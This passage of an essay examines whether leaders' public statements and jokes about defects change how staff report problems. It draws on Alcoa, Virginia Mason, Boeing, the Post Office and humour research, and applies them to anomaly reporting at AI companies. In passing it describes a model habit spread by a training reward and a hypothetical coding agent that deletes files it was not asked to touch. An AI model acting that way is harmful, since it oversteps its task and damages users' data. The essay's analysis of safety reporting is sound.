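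It is much less clear that the speech was responsible. In Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012), Bill O'Rourke, a former head of safety at Alcoa, said that before O'Neill arrived, the company had issued a safety policy signed by its top 12 officers and trained everyone in the company, but neither had improved safety very much. O'Neill then put safety first on the agenda of every meeting. People initially thought he "might be phony".

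O'Neill also required plant managers to call him within 24 hours if anyone, anywhere in the world, was too badly hurt to return to work. Alcoa began to audit health and safety as seriously as its finances. A manager who failed one audit had to explain it to the board of directors. After two failures, O'Rourke said, "your successor goes". New plant managers learned in training not to fail an audit or mess around with safety.

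These rules explain the figures better than the speech does, but the speech is still relevant. O'Rourke believed that the leader's commitment made the system work. He may have been biased, since he admired O'Neill, who had made the job of O'Rourke's department the company's top priority, but his view is plausible. O'Neill also made it embarrassing to drop the subject later by inviting investors to judge him on injuries. EHS Today reported that when Alcoa's lawyers feared that displaying the names of injured employees would bring lawsuits, he promised to cover any damages himself.

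Another problem with using Alcoa as a model for reporting is that its figures count injuries. A manager who could lose his job has a motive to leave a minor injury out of the records, or to get the injured worker back the next morning. O'Rourke noted that the average absence after such an injury had fallen from nearly five days to less than two. He took this to mean that injuries had become less severe, but pressure to return early would also shorten absences.

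### Virginia Mason's admission of a fatal error

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, made a public statement about one particular error and counted its staff's reports before and after the statement. In November 2004, Mary McClinton, aged 69, was having a procedure on a brain aneurysm when the team injected her with an antiseptic instead of a dye, and she died 19 days later. A technician had filled the syringe with the wrong liquid. Both liquids were clear and stood in identical steel bowls.

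Kenney (2011), in *Safety Crusade*, describes how two senior doctors sent a memo to every employee a week after the error. It explained what had happened, blamed the system rather than any individual, and placed responsibility with "all of us". The doctors knew the press would get hold of it. *On its web site, a hospital apologizes for a fatal error* (2005) reports that the hospital also apologised on its website, apparently without regard for the effect on a lawsuit.

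*Hospitals taking safety cues from manufacturers* (Smerd, 2007) quotes a second, more uncomfortable admission from the memo: "Many were aware of the hazard." According to the memo, they had also known of a simple way to prevent it, but nobody had acted. Robert Caplan, one of the hospital's senior doctors, told Kenney that people had come into the room before the accident, seen the setup and wondered whether it was safe, but had gone no further. They were in the same position as the engineer with her polite model, except that the anomaly they had noticed was lethal.

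Staff did start to report much more. The hospital introduced its Patient Safety Alerts in 2002, and by the start of 2004 about a third of employees had made one. At a 2007 ceremony for a safety award named after McClinton, the chief executive, Gary Kaplan, asked an audience of 300 or more how many of them had made an alert, and well over two thirds raised their hands. People at such a ceremony were not a random sample, but by the end of 2014 the hospital was averaging 879 alerts a month, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*.

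Part of the rise came from a change in what counted as an alert, which would have increased the number even if nobody had become more willing to speak up. Until February 2005, only significant events could be alerts, and other concerns went into an older kind of report that often sat on a shelf for months. That month, the hospital abolished the older reports and made every safety concern an alert, which Cathie Furman, the head of quality, said included an outdated tuna sandwich.

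The hospital made many other changes after McClinton's death. It replaced a list of 13 goals for 2005 with the single goal of safety, and it tied executives' pay to measurable improvements. Relias Media's *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* describes a system in which staff must report and can do so at any hour. The hospital must resolve the most serious alerts within 24 hours and the least serious within a week.

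The timing also fits these explanations better than it fits the admission. Kenney put the total at more than 15,000 alerts in a 2011 book, and the hospital recorded its 50,000th in September 2014, so around 70% of the alerts in the first 12 years came in roughly the last four. If public candour had been the main cause, the largest jump should have come soon after the admission, while people were talking about the case. Slow growth makes more sense if staff were gradually learning that reports led to repairs, and Furman remembered them telling her, "You guys finally fixed it."

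Virginia Mason Institute gives much of the credit to a different event, in which the hospital took a doctor off duty after he berated a nurse for reporting that he had ignored a protocol. The institute dates this to 2005, though Kenney places it in the programme's early days and tells the story before that of McClinton's death. Staff heard about it from each other, not from a public statement.

The best evidence that the public admission had an effect comes from other hospitals. In Virginia Mason Institute's *Terrible Tragedy — and Powerful Legacy — of Preventable Death*, Furman recalls a call from a state regulator a month after McClinton died. The regulator said that every hospital the office had surveyed since the death had used the same bowls of clear liquid, and that every one had changed its process because of the case. Staff at those hospitals did not have Virginia Mason's new goal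 or alert rules, so none of the internal explanations applies to them.

This story is second-hand and comes from an organisation that is proud of its record, but it is believable because the change was cheap and the danger obvious. It supports disclosure more than any particular tone. The other hospitals needed to know about the bowls, and they could have acted on a dry technical notice as well as on an apology. Another hospital had made a similar error two years earlier and kept quiet about it.

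### Boeing after the door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Four days later Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, told a company-wide meeting that the company would begin by "acknowledging our mistake", and Boeing made his remarks public. That spring Boeing reported that submissions to Speak Up, its internal channel for safety and quality concerns, had risen by more than 500% compared with the same period of 2023.

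Calhoun was speaking to employees, so this case doesn't really test whether words meant for outsiders reach insiders. Too much else also happened in the same month to isolate the effect of his words.

The accident itself gave staff a reason to report. Investigators soon found that the plug had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place, after workers had opened it for a repair. Any mechanic who had seen a missing bolt or an incomplete record now knew what it could lead to. In the earlier example's terms, the accident raised p, the probability that an anomaly matters, and would have done so even if Calhoun had said nothing.

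The FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day and announced an audit of Boeing's production within a week. Staff who expect an inspector to find a fault have a good reason to report it first. Later in January, the FAA refused to let Boeing increase production of the 737 MAX, which reduced the pressure to build faster.

Boeing also ran its own campaign, stopping work at its 737 factory for a day so that employees could discuss quality and encouraging them to use Speak Up. An advertised channel will get more reports, including some that staff would previously have made to a supervisor. Reporting had plenty of room to grow, because a panel of experts reviewing Boeing for the regulator found in February that employees were confused about the reporting channels and that some feared retaliation.

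More detailed figures could partly separate these causes. If the audit mattered most, reports should have risen fastest in the factories that the inspectors visited. If the campaign mattered most, reports through Speak Up should have risen while those through other channels fell, with a jump in Speak Up reports after the day of discussions. Calhoun's admission reached the whole company, including employees in the defence business who do not build airliners, so a large rise among them would be modest evidence that his words had an effect. The total of 500% is compatible with all of these explanations, though the accident and the campaign seem likely to account for most of it. What the admission added is unknown, but it did not stop people from reporting.

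### The Post Office and its bugs

The UK Post Office is the only one of the four cases in which a leader wanted to make a defect sound less serious. Faults in its accounting system, Horizon, could make money appear to be missing from a branch, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches in cases linked to Horizon. In July 2013, independent investigators were about to publish their first report on the system. Emails published by the Horizon inquiry show that the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked her husband for a non-emotive word for computer bugs. He suggested "exception" or "anomaly".

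By July 2013, the Post Office knew of specific bugs that had affected dozens of branches, so calling them "anomalies" made known faults sound unconfirmed. The word is fine for something nobody has investigated yet, such as the model that thanks the compiler.

The Post Office had started a weekly call, on the advice of a barrister, Simon Clarke, in which departments could share problems with Horizon. In August Clarke wrote that he had been told of an instruction to shred the minutes. If that is right, the instruction was a much more direct attack on internal reporting than any euphemism.

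But there is little reason to think the new word caused it. Written records of bugs were dangerous to the Post Office because it might have to disclose them to people it had prosecuted, and that would have been true whatever it called them. The Post Office had also been defensive for years before Vennells looked for a word that suited its position. In 2010 a senior manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report on why Horizon could be trusted, and he told the inquiry he had been instructed to set out only the reassuring side.

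The case is therefore better evidence that public language reflects an organisation's priorities than that it creates them. An employee who hears the boss call a known bug an "anomaly" can still guess that a report with "bug" in the title will not be welcome. Leaders who joke about a defect may reveal their priorities in the same way, and staff who notice are responding to those priorities as much as to the joke.

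### Why a passing joke is a weaker signal

There is fairly good evidence that leaders' public statements reach staff when a company is constantly in the news or its leaders repeat the message internally, but only weak evidence that the statements then change what staff do. In all four cases, leaders did more than talk, and at Boeing and Virginia Mason the crucial statements went directly to employees. Field experiments on how leaders talk to their own staff are more informative, but they concern messages that staff were meant to hear.

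A joke probably has less effect than the statements in these cases. O'Neill repeated his message at every meeting for 13 years, and staff took time to stop suspecting he was a phony. The workers in Zohar and Luria's study also needed to see a stable pattern before they drew conclusions about priorities. O'Neill's message was also easy to interpret, whereas one engineer may take "extra goblins" to mean that defects are trivial and another that it is safe to talk about them. If staff split evenly between these readings, the reporting rate may hardly change. A leader also risks almost nothing by joking, while Virginia Mason exposed itself to a lawsuit and O'Neill risked his own money, which gave staff some reason to believe them.

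A joke can reach more employees than a sober safety message and still change the behavior of fewer. If 90% of a company's 2,000 employees see a meme and it changes how one in 100 of them reports problems, it affects 18 people. If only 39% see a sober safety message but it changes how one in ten of them reports problems, it affects 78. These numbers are invented, apart from the 39%, and a meme could easily have more effect if its author kept returning to the theme. Altman made several goblin jokes over a few weeks, which is more repetition than a single post but much less than 13 years of meetings. During the same weeks, OpenAI's staff could also see that the company had traced the goblins to a reward and removed that reward.

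## How jokes and harmless outcomes change judgments of severity

Suppose the engineer sees her chief executive's joke about the last defect and takes it as a guide to her own work. The joke will discourage her from reporting the next anomaly only if it makes that anomaly seem less serious. In the running example, it lowered her estimate of the probability that the anomaly mattered from 5% to 3%. Those numbers were invented, but psychologists have used advertisements, complaints and job interviews to test whether joking about a problem makes it seem less serious. It often does, though usually not by much, and some of the same experiments found that joking has benefits.

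When a joke lowers someone's estimate of an anomaly's severity, the lower estimate may not be a mistake. If the anomaly is trivial, the lower estimate saves them a quarter of an hour.

### Why people laugh at things that are wrong

According to benign violation theory, people find something funny when it seems wrong and harmless at the same time. Tickling, for example, is a mock attack, and it stops being funny if the attacker seems serious. *Benign Violations* (McGraw and Warren, 2010) proposes three reasons a violation can seem harmless: another norm permits it, the audience doesn't care much about the norm it breaks, or it feels remote.

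Five small experiments tested the theory. In one, 66 people on a university campus read pairs of short stories. One pair was about a dying father who tells his son to do whatever he wishes with his remains. The son buries the ashes in one version and snorts them in the other. On average across the pairs, 44% of participants said the shocking version made them laugh, compared with 5% for the ordinary version. In another experiment, a research assistant watched 73 people read about the ashes. Of those who could see the son's behaviour as both wrong and acceptable, 44% smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of the rest.

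People who cared less about the norm were also more likely to be amused when it was broken. When 39 students read about a church that raffled off a Hummer to attract members, churchgoers and non-churchgoers were about equally likely to be disgusted, but 92% of the non-churchgoers were also amused, compared with 62% of the churchgoers. By analogy, a product manager may find a goblin in an error message funnier than the engineer who has to explain how it got there.

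In these experiments, McGraw and Warren varied how harmless something seemed and measured how much it amused people. The results are good evidence about what makes people laugh, but they don't show whether a leader's joke about a defect leads people to believe that the defect is harmless. McGraw and Warren do think that laughter signals to other people that a violation is "indeed okay", but they didn't test this.

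In these studies, amusement usually accompanied disgust rather than replacing it, which is reassuring. One experiment gave 36 students a scenario in which a man behaved indecently with a kitten that either enjoyed the contact or didn't. More students were amused when the kitten enjoyed it (61% against 28%), but 72% of each group thought the behaviour was wrong. An engineer can presumably also laugh at a strange output and still think that somebody should fix it.

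### Funny warnings and funny complaints

McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015), in *Not a Problem*, showed people funny and serious versions of public service announcements. Those who saw the funny version judged the issue less important to solve. When the researchers then worked with a non-profit that teaches young adults about sexual health, funny announcements were less effective than a serious one at getting people to search for health information. This second result is more relevant to AI companies because it concerns what people did, and looking something up is a little like deciding to investigate an anomaly.

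A follow-up by one of the three researchers, Schiro's (2016) *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices*, makes the effect look smaller. Across four studies with 985 participants, Schiro found that humour had two opposing effects. Among people who liked an ad equally, those who found it funnier thought the problem it addressed was less serious, but the correlation was weak (about −0.15, which explains about 2% of the variation in their judgements). People also tended to like funny ads more, and those who liked an ad took the problem more seriously. When Schiro didn't adjust for liking, the correlation between funniness and seriousness was almost exactly zero.

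A leader's joke may have a worse effect than that zero. Liking an ad probably helps because the ad includes a request, such as to wear a seat belt. Altman's "extra goblins" meme didn't include a request to investigate anything, so liking it may not have offset the trivialising effect, though nobody has tested this.

A joke may make a problem seem smaller even if people don't find it funny. In Schiro's last study, 81 undergraduates watched either a funny ad or a heartwarming one on the same topic. In the funny seat-belt ad, two men hanging upside down in a wrecked car congratulate each other on not getting a ticket. In the heartwarming one, a little girl reminds her father to buckle up. Students who saw a funny ad rated the problem at 5.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.55 for those who saw a heartwarming ad. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the students did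 not find the funny ads reliably funnier than the others. If the result holds, a joke that falls flat still makes the problem seem smaller, without the benefit of being liked. *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, a paper on persuasion, describes a similar mix of effects, in which people resist a message less if they find it funny, but the attempt at humour also makes them resist it more, however funny they find it.

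Research on complaints is closer to the situation of someone reporting an anomaly. PsyPost (2015) describes a study, also by McGraw, Warren and a colleague, in which customers' funny complaints got more attention from other customers than serious ones did, but were less likely to win sympathy or a response that fixed the problem. Similarly, if an engineer jokes in a chat channel that the new model has fallen in love with the compiler, colleagues might respond with laughing emojis without anyone taking responsibility for the problem.

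If staff copy their leaders' tone, they could mention more anomalies but fix fewer. A company that counted only mentions would think its safety culture was improving. The remedy is fairly easy, because the engineer can still joke in the channel and also log the anomaly in plain words.

### Joking about one's own faults

A chief executive who jokes about a model's defect is admitting a fault in the company's product. In *The impression management benefits of humorous self-disclosures*, Bitterly and Schweitzer (2019) examined how people react when somebody admits a weakness with a joke. In one of their five studies, 302 online participants read about a chef at a job interview who admits that his food lacks seasoning when he cooks in a rush. For some participants, he added, "It's hard when there's never enough THYME." Others read the same sentence with "time" instead.

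The pun made the admission less believable. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated its truth at 3.22 on average with the pun and 4.20 without it. Two later studies, with 600 and 402 participants, also found that a joke made an admission seem less true. The differences in the three studies ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, much larger than the effects in Schiro's research.

But the jokes did not make the weakness seem less important. In the last study, some participants read about a would-be architect who admits to being bad at maths. Those who read a version with a joke about geometry were more likely to doubt the admission. They were about as convinced as the others that poor maths would be a problem for an architect (5.41 out of 7 with the joke and 5.14 without, not a reliable difference).

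This distinction matters for model defects. By the time Altman posted his meme, users had seen goblins for months, so no joke could have persuaded OpenAI's staff that the defect wasn't real. A joke could do more harm when the evidence is thin, for example if a leader jokes about a rumour that a new model sometimes ignores instructions. Staff might then doubt the rumour, and someone who sees the model ignore an instruction once might blame her own prompt.

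Bitterly and Schweitzer also found benefits to joking about a weakness. In another study, a job candidate who joked about having a bad memory scored 5.88 out of 7 for warmth. A candidate who admitted it plainly scored 5.21, and one who claimed to have no weakness scored 4.43. The candidate who joked also seemed more competent than the other two. If staff judge their leaders the same way, they may find it easier to raise a half-formed suspicion with a leader who jokes about model defects than with one who is solemn about them, and much easier than with one who denies the models have any.

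But a job candidate has less power than the interviewer, while a chief executive has far more power than an engineer. Bitterly and Schweitzer did not test whether power changes the effect. A joke from someone who can't be fired for the defect may seem more like a sign that the matter is closed than a brave admission.

### Funny bosses and broken rules

Two studies avoid the problem of imaginary job candidates by asking employees about their own bosses. In *The mixed blessing of leader sense of humor* (2018), Yam, Christian and colleagues surveyed 215 people in China who worked full-time while studying for an MBA, and 200 employees in the United States. Each person completed three surveys, 10 to 14 days apart. They rated their leader's sense of humour in the first, and how acceptable rude or improper behaviour was at their workplace in the second. In the third, they reported their own misconduct,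 from making fun of colleagues to taking company property.

Employees with funnier leaders admitted to slightly more misconduct. The correlation was 0.22 in China and 0.15 in the United States, so a leader's humour accounted for about 5% and 2% of the variation in misconduct. The belief that breaking norms was acceptable explained part of the link. However, employees in both countries reported little misconduct, with average scores near the bottom of the scale.

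In the American survey, a leader's humour was more closely related to how much energy and attention employees put into their work, with a correlation of 0.23. Employees with funnier leaders also reported slightly better relationships with them. When leaders often used sarcasm or teasing, humour was more strongly linked to misconduct through employees' sense that breaking norms was acceptable, and the benefit from better relationships disappeared. Jokes about a model don't have these effects unless they are really about the person who trained it.

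The surveys can't show that humour caused any of this, because people who break rules may find their bosses funnier. But Yam and colleagues cite experimental evidence for one step. Men who had heard sexist jokes later believed that people would be more tolerant of sexism, while sexist remarks without humour had no such effect. So a joke can change what people think others will accept, which is close to what researchers measure as safety climate.

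It is less clear which norms humour would weaken at an AI company. A funny leader might make staff less strict about logging anomalies. But many workplaces also have an unwritten rule against bothering busy colleagues with vague worries, and if humour loosens that rule too, staff might mention more anomalies. Yam and colleagues asked about coming in late and taking company property, which are poor guides to how staff would treat either rule.

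### Lucky escapes

A harmless outcome can make a hazard seem smaller even when no one jokes about it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn less from near misses than from obvious failures because managers count a near miss as a success. Managers then feel safer, even if only luck prevented the disaster. To study this, the researchers showed participants on-screen data about failures and gave only some of them an extra paragraph about near misses.

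Researchers distinguish the risk people feel from the risk that statistics would give, and the two can diverge widely. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes files that nobody asked it to touch. Its developers think there is a 50% chance that backups will always prevent serious damage and a 50% chance that one deletion in ten will do serious damage. By their estimates, the risk from the next deletion is 5%.

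The agent then deletes files five times, and each time the developers recover them from backups without harm. If one deletion in ten were dangerous, five harmless ones in a row would still happen 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the run is only weak evidence of safety. The chance that deletions are this dangerous falls from 50% to 37%, and the risk from the next one falls from 5% to 3.7%. The developers are right to feel a little safer, but they may well feel that the backups have solved the problem.

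Each shuttle that landed safely after losing foam made the next foam strike seem more acceptable to NASA, which closely fits Dillon and Tinsley's argument. But *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), which examines near misses as one reason people are underprepared for known hazards such as hurricanes, concludes that they can either increase or reduce risk-taking.

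How serious a near miss seems presumably depends on whether people remember the escape or the danger. A leader's words may have the most influence here, because a near miss can truthfully be described either way. "The backups worked" and "we were an hour away from losing a customer's data" could refer to the same deletion. The first makes the incident seem minor without using humour, and staff may find it more convincing than a meme because it sounds like an engineering judgement.

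Most odd outputs are not near misses in this sense. A misplaced goblin, for example, would have been harmless without any luck. If there was any luck, it was that the reward happened to encourage a harmless habit. A different reward might have spread a worse one just as widely. People who judge such a defect by its outcome may therefore overlook how the reward spread the habit, which is the part most likely to cause harm next time.

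### From short scenarios to strange outputs

Most participants in the humour experiments were students or online workers, and Bitterly and Schweitzer paid their online participants 25 to 30 cents to read one short exchange. These participants had little to judge by except what they had just read. An engineer examining a model can rerun the prompt, search the logs and ask a colleague, so a joke should affect her judgement less. But she is also much busier, which may make her more willing to accept any excuse to move on.

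Timing is a bigger problem. Participants judged the same issue that the joke was about, usually within minutes, whereas staff at an AI company would hear a joke about one defect and might not see the next anomaly for weeks. Bitterly and Schweitzer suggest that humour might also affect how people judge a speaker's later claims, but they left this for future research.

Humour could even become more persuasive over time. Schiro describes an experiment in which people listened to either stand-up comedy or serious commentary on topics such as gun control. The two were about equally persuasive at first, but a week later there was some evidence that the comedy was more persuasive. One explanation is that people remember the message and forget that they had dismissed it as a joke. People also tend to remember funny material better. OpenAI's staff will probably remember the goblins for years, and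 the jokes may have helped to preserve the lesson, but only if staff also remember that a reward caused the goblins.

### When most oddities really are trivial

A leader who treats every anomaly as serious also does harm, because most odd outputs are trivial and investigating one properly takes days. Staff who have to treat a stray adjective as an emergency will soon stop taking real emergencies seriously.

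Suppose staff at an AI company log 1,000 anomalies in a year. Ten are symptoms of serious training defects, each with a different cause, and the other 990 are harmless. If each investigation takes three working days, investigating every anomaly would take 3,000 working days, or about 14 people working full-time for a year, and 99% of that effort would go to harmless anomalies.

The company therefore gives each anomaly a severity score from 0 to 7 and investigates only those above a threshold. The scoring is imperfect, so some serious defects get low scores. The table compares two possible thresholds, again with invented numbers.

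| | Investigate scores of 3 or more | Investigate scores of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious defects found** | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| **Harmless anomalies investigated** | 192 of 990 | 46 of 990 |
| **Total investigations** | 200 | 50 |
| **Working days** | 600 | 150 |

The lower threshold finds four additional serious defects but takes 450 more days of work, or about 112 days for each additional defect. A defect in a model that takes months to train could easily waste more time than that. The lower threshold is therefore reasonable only if the additional defects are that serious.

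It is also discouraging for the investigators, because 24 out of 25 investigations find nothing serious. If ten people share the 200 investigations equally, each has a 42% chance of spending the whole year on false alarms. Someone with that experience could sensibly conclude that anomalies are harmless, even if they had never heard a leader joke about one.

If a leader's jokes led triage staff to score every anomaly two points lower, this would have the same effect as raising the threshold from 3 to 5. The company would miss four more serious defects and might not notice, because its investigators would have more free time and a better success rate. The humour experiments give no reason to expect such a large and general shift. It seems more likely that staff would dismiss anomalies similar to the one their leader joked about.

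That could be good if funny anomalies are usually harmless. Suppose that at the lower threshold, staff drop the 100 funniest of the 200 anomalies they would have investigated, which saves 300 days. If only one of the 100 is a symptom of a serious defect, the time saved may be worth missing it. But if funniness is unrelated to seriousness, the company will miss about four serious defects, half of those it would have found.

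Funny anomalies may be safer than average, since people are less likely to laugh at something that frightens them. But they are reacting to the symptom, and a funny symptom can have a serious cause. The goblins, for example, came from a reward whose effects spread far beyond its intended setting. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. A company with 100 dismissed anomalies could start by investigating 20 of them at random, which would take 60 days. If four of the 100 came from serious defects, it would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one.

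## Whether leaders' words change how much staff report

A company can investigate or dismiss an anomaly only if someone has logged it. If leaders' words affect how much staff log, the effect should be visible in hospitals and factories, where researchers have compared teams under different managers for about three decades. There is good evidence that people work more safely when their direct supervisor regularly talks about safety. The evidence that such talk increases reporting is weaker, partly because it is hard to tell whether a rise in reports is a good sign.

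### More recorded errors under better managers

Amy Edmondson came across this problem when she studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors. But *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported that units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit had higher rates of detected errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to be making more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

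Edmondson's explanation was that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She argued that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. She also brought in a second researcher, who interviewed and observed the nurses without knowing her findings. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, nurse managers in the less open units tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made a mistake "was made to feel like a two-year-old". In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

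Nurses in the two units with the most reports told the second researcher that mistakes were natural and normal to document. They also said that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, and that this was why nobody was afraid to mention one. Reason and Marx recommend this combination of forgiving the person and taking the hazard seriously. But these units may also have handled more dangerous drugs than the others, which would give nurses a reason to record errors whoever was in charge.

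Eight units is a small sample, and the counts alone can't show how much of the tenfold gap came from willingness to report. If the open units recorded 90% of their errors and the closed units 9%, both groups made errors at the same rate. But if the closed units recorded 30% and the open units still recorded 90%, the open units made more than three times as many errors. The interviews make the first possibility more believable, but they don't rule out the second.

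### Finding the missing denominator

Report counts at AI companies can be misleading in the same way. Suppose staff at one company could detect 50 anomalies in a month and report 40 of them, while staff at another could detect 300 and report 60. The second company has 50% more reports, but its reporting rate is 20%, compared with 80% at the first. If the first company then releases a better model that produces only 20 anomalies a month, and staff report 16, its reports fall by 60% even though staff are no less willing to speak up.

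Hospitals can rarely calculate this rate, because a drug error that nobody reports may leave no trace. AI companies could calculate it more easily, because they can keep a record of what a model writes. AI judges like those Sheahan describes at OpenAI could search for defects in the same test conversations that employees have read.

For example, suppose employees report 40 anomalies from a month of test conversations. The judges flag 100 anomalies in the same conversations, including 20 that employees reported. Employees therefore reported 20% of what the judges found. If they also reported 20% of the anomalies the judges missed, the conversations contain about 200 anomalies in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish are in the next catch.

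The true total is probably higher than 200 and the true rate lower than 20%, because employees and judges are both likely to catch the conspicuous anomalies and miss the subtle ones. The judges also find only the kinds of anomaly they look for. If they search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, they would miss a model that thanks the compiler, because that doesn't annoy users. The estimate also doesn't show whether engineers who didn't report an anomaly saw it and kept quiet or overlooked it, so the company would still have to ask some of them.

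Even a rough denominator would improve on the field studies of leaders described below, none of which had one. Most did not count reports at all.

### Experiments on what supervisors talk about

In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar (2002) tested the effect of supervisors' conversations by changing them. Workers at one company described their most recent exchange with their supervisor, and each week the supervisors learned how often safety had come up. The section managers above them saw the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was a high priority.

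*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports that the share of exchanges in which safety came up soon rose from 9% to around 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly and safety climate improved in the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback. The 18 control groups showed no such changes.

As at Alcoa, some injuries may have gone unrecorded. But the improvement was probably real, because workers' use of earplugs also changed significantly, and that is hard to fake. It is less clear that supervisors' words caused the improvement, because Zohar also set out to change how supervisors monitored and rewarded safe work, and the section managers treated safety as a performance goal.

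The 2003 paper extended the method to three more companies and added regular summaries for senior managers, which showed them that safer habits did not reduce output. One company was an oil refinery with 13 supervisors and 121 workers. In its refining section, the share of exchanges that touched on safety rose from about 35% to 50% during three months of feedback, then to about 70% in the four months after the feedback stopped. Zohar and Luria took this as a sign that senior managers had changed what they expected of supervisors. But every supervisor at the refinery received feedback, so it had no control group.

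Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, came closest to testing talk by itself. At a company that builds sections of large metal structures and employed 364 workers in 26 teams, they randomly chose the supervisors of 13 teams to receive feedback. One supervisor who was about to retire refused, so they moved his team to the control group and randomly picked a replacement.

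The researchers phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times of day and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their supervisor in their last conversation. Each supervisor in the feedback group then saw his team's average answers as three bars on a graph and chose a target for each bar. He did this twice, six weeks apart, in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. A graduate student with about an hour's training ran each session and gave no advice on how to reach the targets.

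The table shows the average results. The conversation ratings come from the two rounds of phone calls, and the other measures from about two months before and after the whole programme.

| | Feedback, before | Feedback, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance of safety in the last conversation (1–3)** | 1.84 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| **Importance of speed in the last conversation (1–3)** | 2.27 | 1.41 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
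| **Safety climate (1–5)** | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| **Workload (1–5)** | 2.75 | 2.37 | 2.73 | 2.64 |
| **Workers' ratings of their own safe behaviour (1–5)** | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
| **Outside safety audit (1–10)** | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

The audits are the most convincing result, because the two consultants who did them did not know which teams were in which group. Safety climate also improved by about half a point (roughly 0.7 standard deviations) more in the feedback group than in the control group, which is a large effect for two short meetings per supervisor. Nobody knows how long it lasted, because the company changed owners and the researchers had to cancel the follow-up planned for a year later. The published average rating for teamwork also looks wrong, because it starts at 0.77 on a scale whose lowest value is 1.

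Even this experiment does not fully separate the effect of supervisors' words from the effect of their actions. The climate questionnaire included, for instance, an item on whether the supervisor frequently checked that everyone was obeying the safety rules, so the higher scores suggest that supervisors had also begun to act differently. The supervisors who stressed safety more also stressed speed much less. Their workers felt less overloaded and may have worked more safely because they were less rushed. That would support the view that incentives and deadlines matter more than tone.

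The experiment changed which subjects supervisors stressed, not how seriously they spoke. A supervisor who reminded his team about the guard rail with a joke could have been rated as highly on safety as one who did it sternly, if his workers felt that he cared. So the experiment supports the idea that staff notice what their supervisor keeps bringing up, but it provides no evidence on whether lighthearted or serious talk works better.

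### Inclusive leaders and leaders who keep their word

Research on nurses deals more directly with reporting, but most of it relies on surveys. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) introduced the idea of leader inclusiveness, defined as "words and deeds" by leaders that invite and appreciate others' contributions. For example, a doctor might ask the most junior nurse in the room what she has noticed and thank her for the answer.

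Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units that were already working on quality improvement projects. As they expected, units with more inclusive leaders had more psychological safety, and staff in psychologically safer units were more engaged in the projects. Their definition of inclusive leadership combines words with deeds, so the results can't show which matters. Engaging in an official project is also easier than reporting an error, since nobody has to admit to anything.

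Munn, Lynn and Knafl (2023) surveyed more than 650 nurses and nurse managers for *A study of error reporting by nurses*, and also concluded that inclusive leaders, a good safety climate and psychological safety are important for speaking up. For *Readiness to report medical treatment errors*, Naveh, Katz-Navon and Stern (2006) used a questionnaire in internal medicine, surgery and intensive care departments, and found that a department's safety climate may affect how its staff use the reporting system. Neither study changed what leaders said or did. Staff who readily report problems may also make their manager seem more inclusive, because she hears about problems early and has less reason to lose her temper.

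The most useful survey, Leroy and colleagues' *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety* (2012), covers nursing teams in Belgium. A head nurse wants her staff to follow the safety rules and also to tell her when they have broken them, but the more strictly she insists on the rules, the harder it may be for staff to admit breaking them. Leroy and colleagues asked whether she can avoid this conflict by matching her actions to her words.

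Researchers surveyed nurses on 54 teams in four hospitals and looked at reported errors six months later. The nurses submitted their answers anonymously in a sealed box or envelope, according to Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk*. Teams whose head nurses acted on what they said about safety gave it a higher priority and had more psychological safety. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer treatment errors to the head nurse, while teams with more psychological safety reported more.

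When staff make fewer errors but report a larger share of them, the number of reports can stay the same. Suppose a nursing team makes 100 errors in six months and reports 30. A new head nurse keeps her promises about safety, and the team now makes 50 errors in six months and reports 60% of them. She still receives 30 reports, even though errors have halved and the reporting rate has doubled. Someone looking only at the number of reports would conclude that she had made no difference.

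Leroy and colleagues also found that the link between giving safety priority and fewer reported errors was stronger in teams with more psychological safety. This makes sense if those teams' reports more closely match the real number of errors. In a team where people are afraid to report errors, a low count may only mean that they are hiding them.

The Belgian survey addresses words and deeds more directly than the others, but it measured how well they matched, not the effect of either alone. *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, by Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues, noted that earlier research had shown leaders' safety expectations and actions both matter, but not that they need to agree. If they do need to agree, a chief executive's joke about a model defect would do little harm when staff can see the company working hard on the cause, and a solemn statement would do little good when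 they can see the company ignoring it.

### When senior managers ask for problems and don't fix them

Most of these studies concern immediate supervisors, but Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested what happens when chief executives and other senior managers visit frontline staff. Many hospitals in the United States and Britain had adopted such visits after one health system reported that they improved its safety climate.

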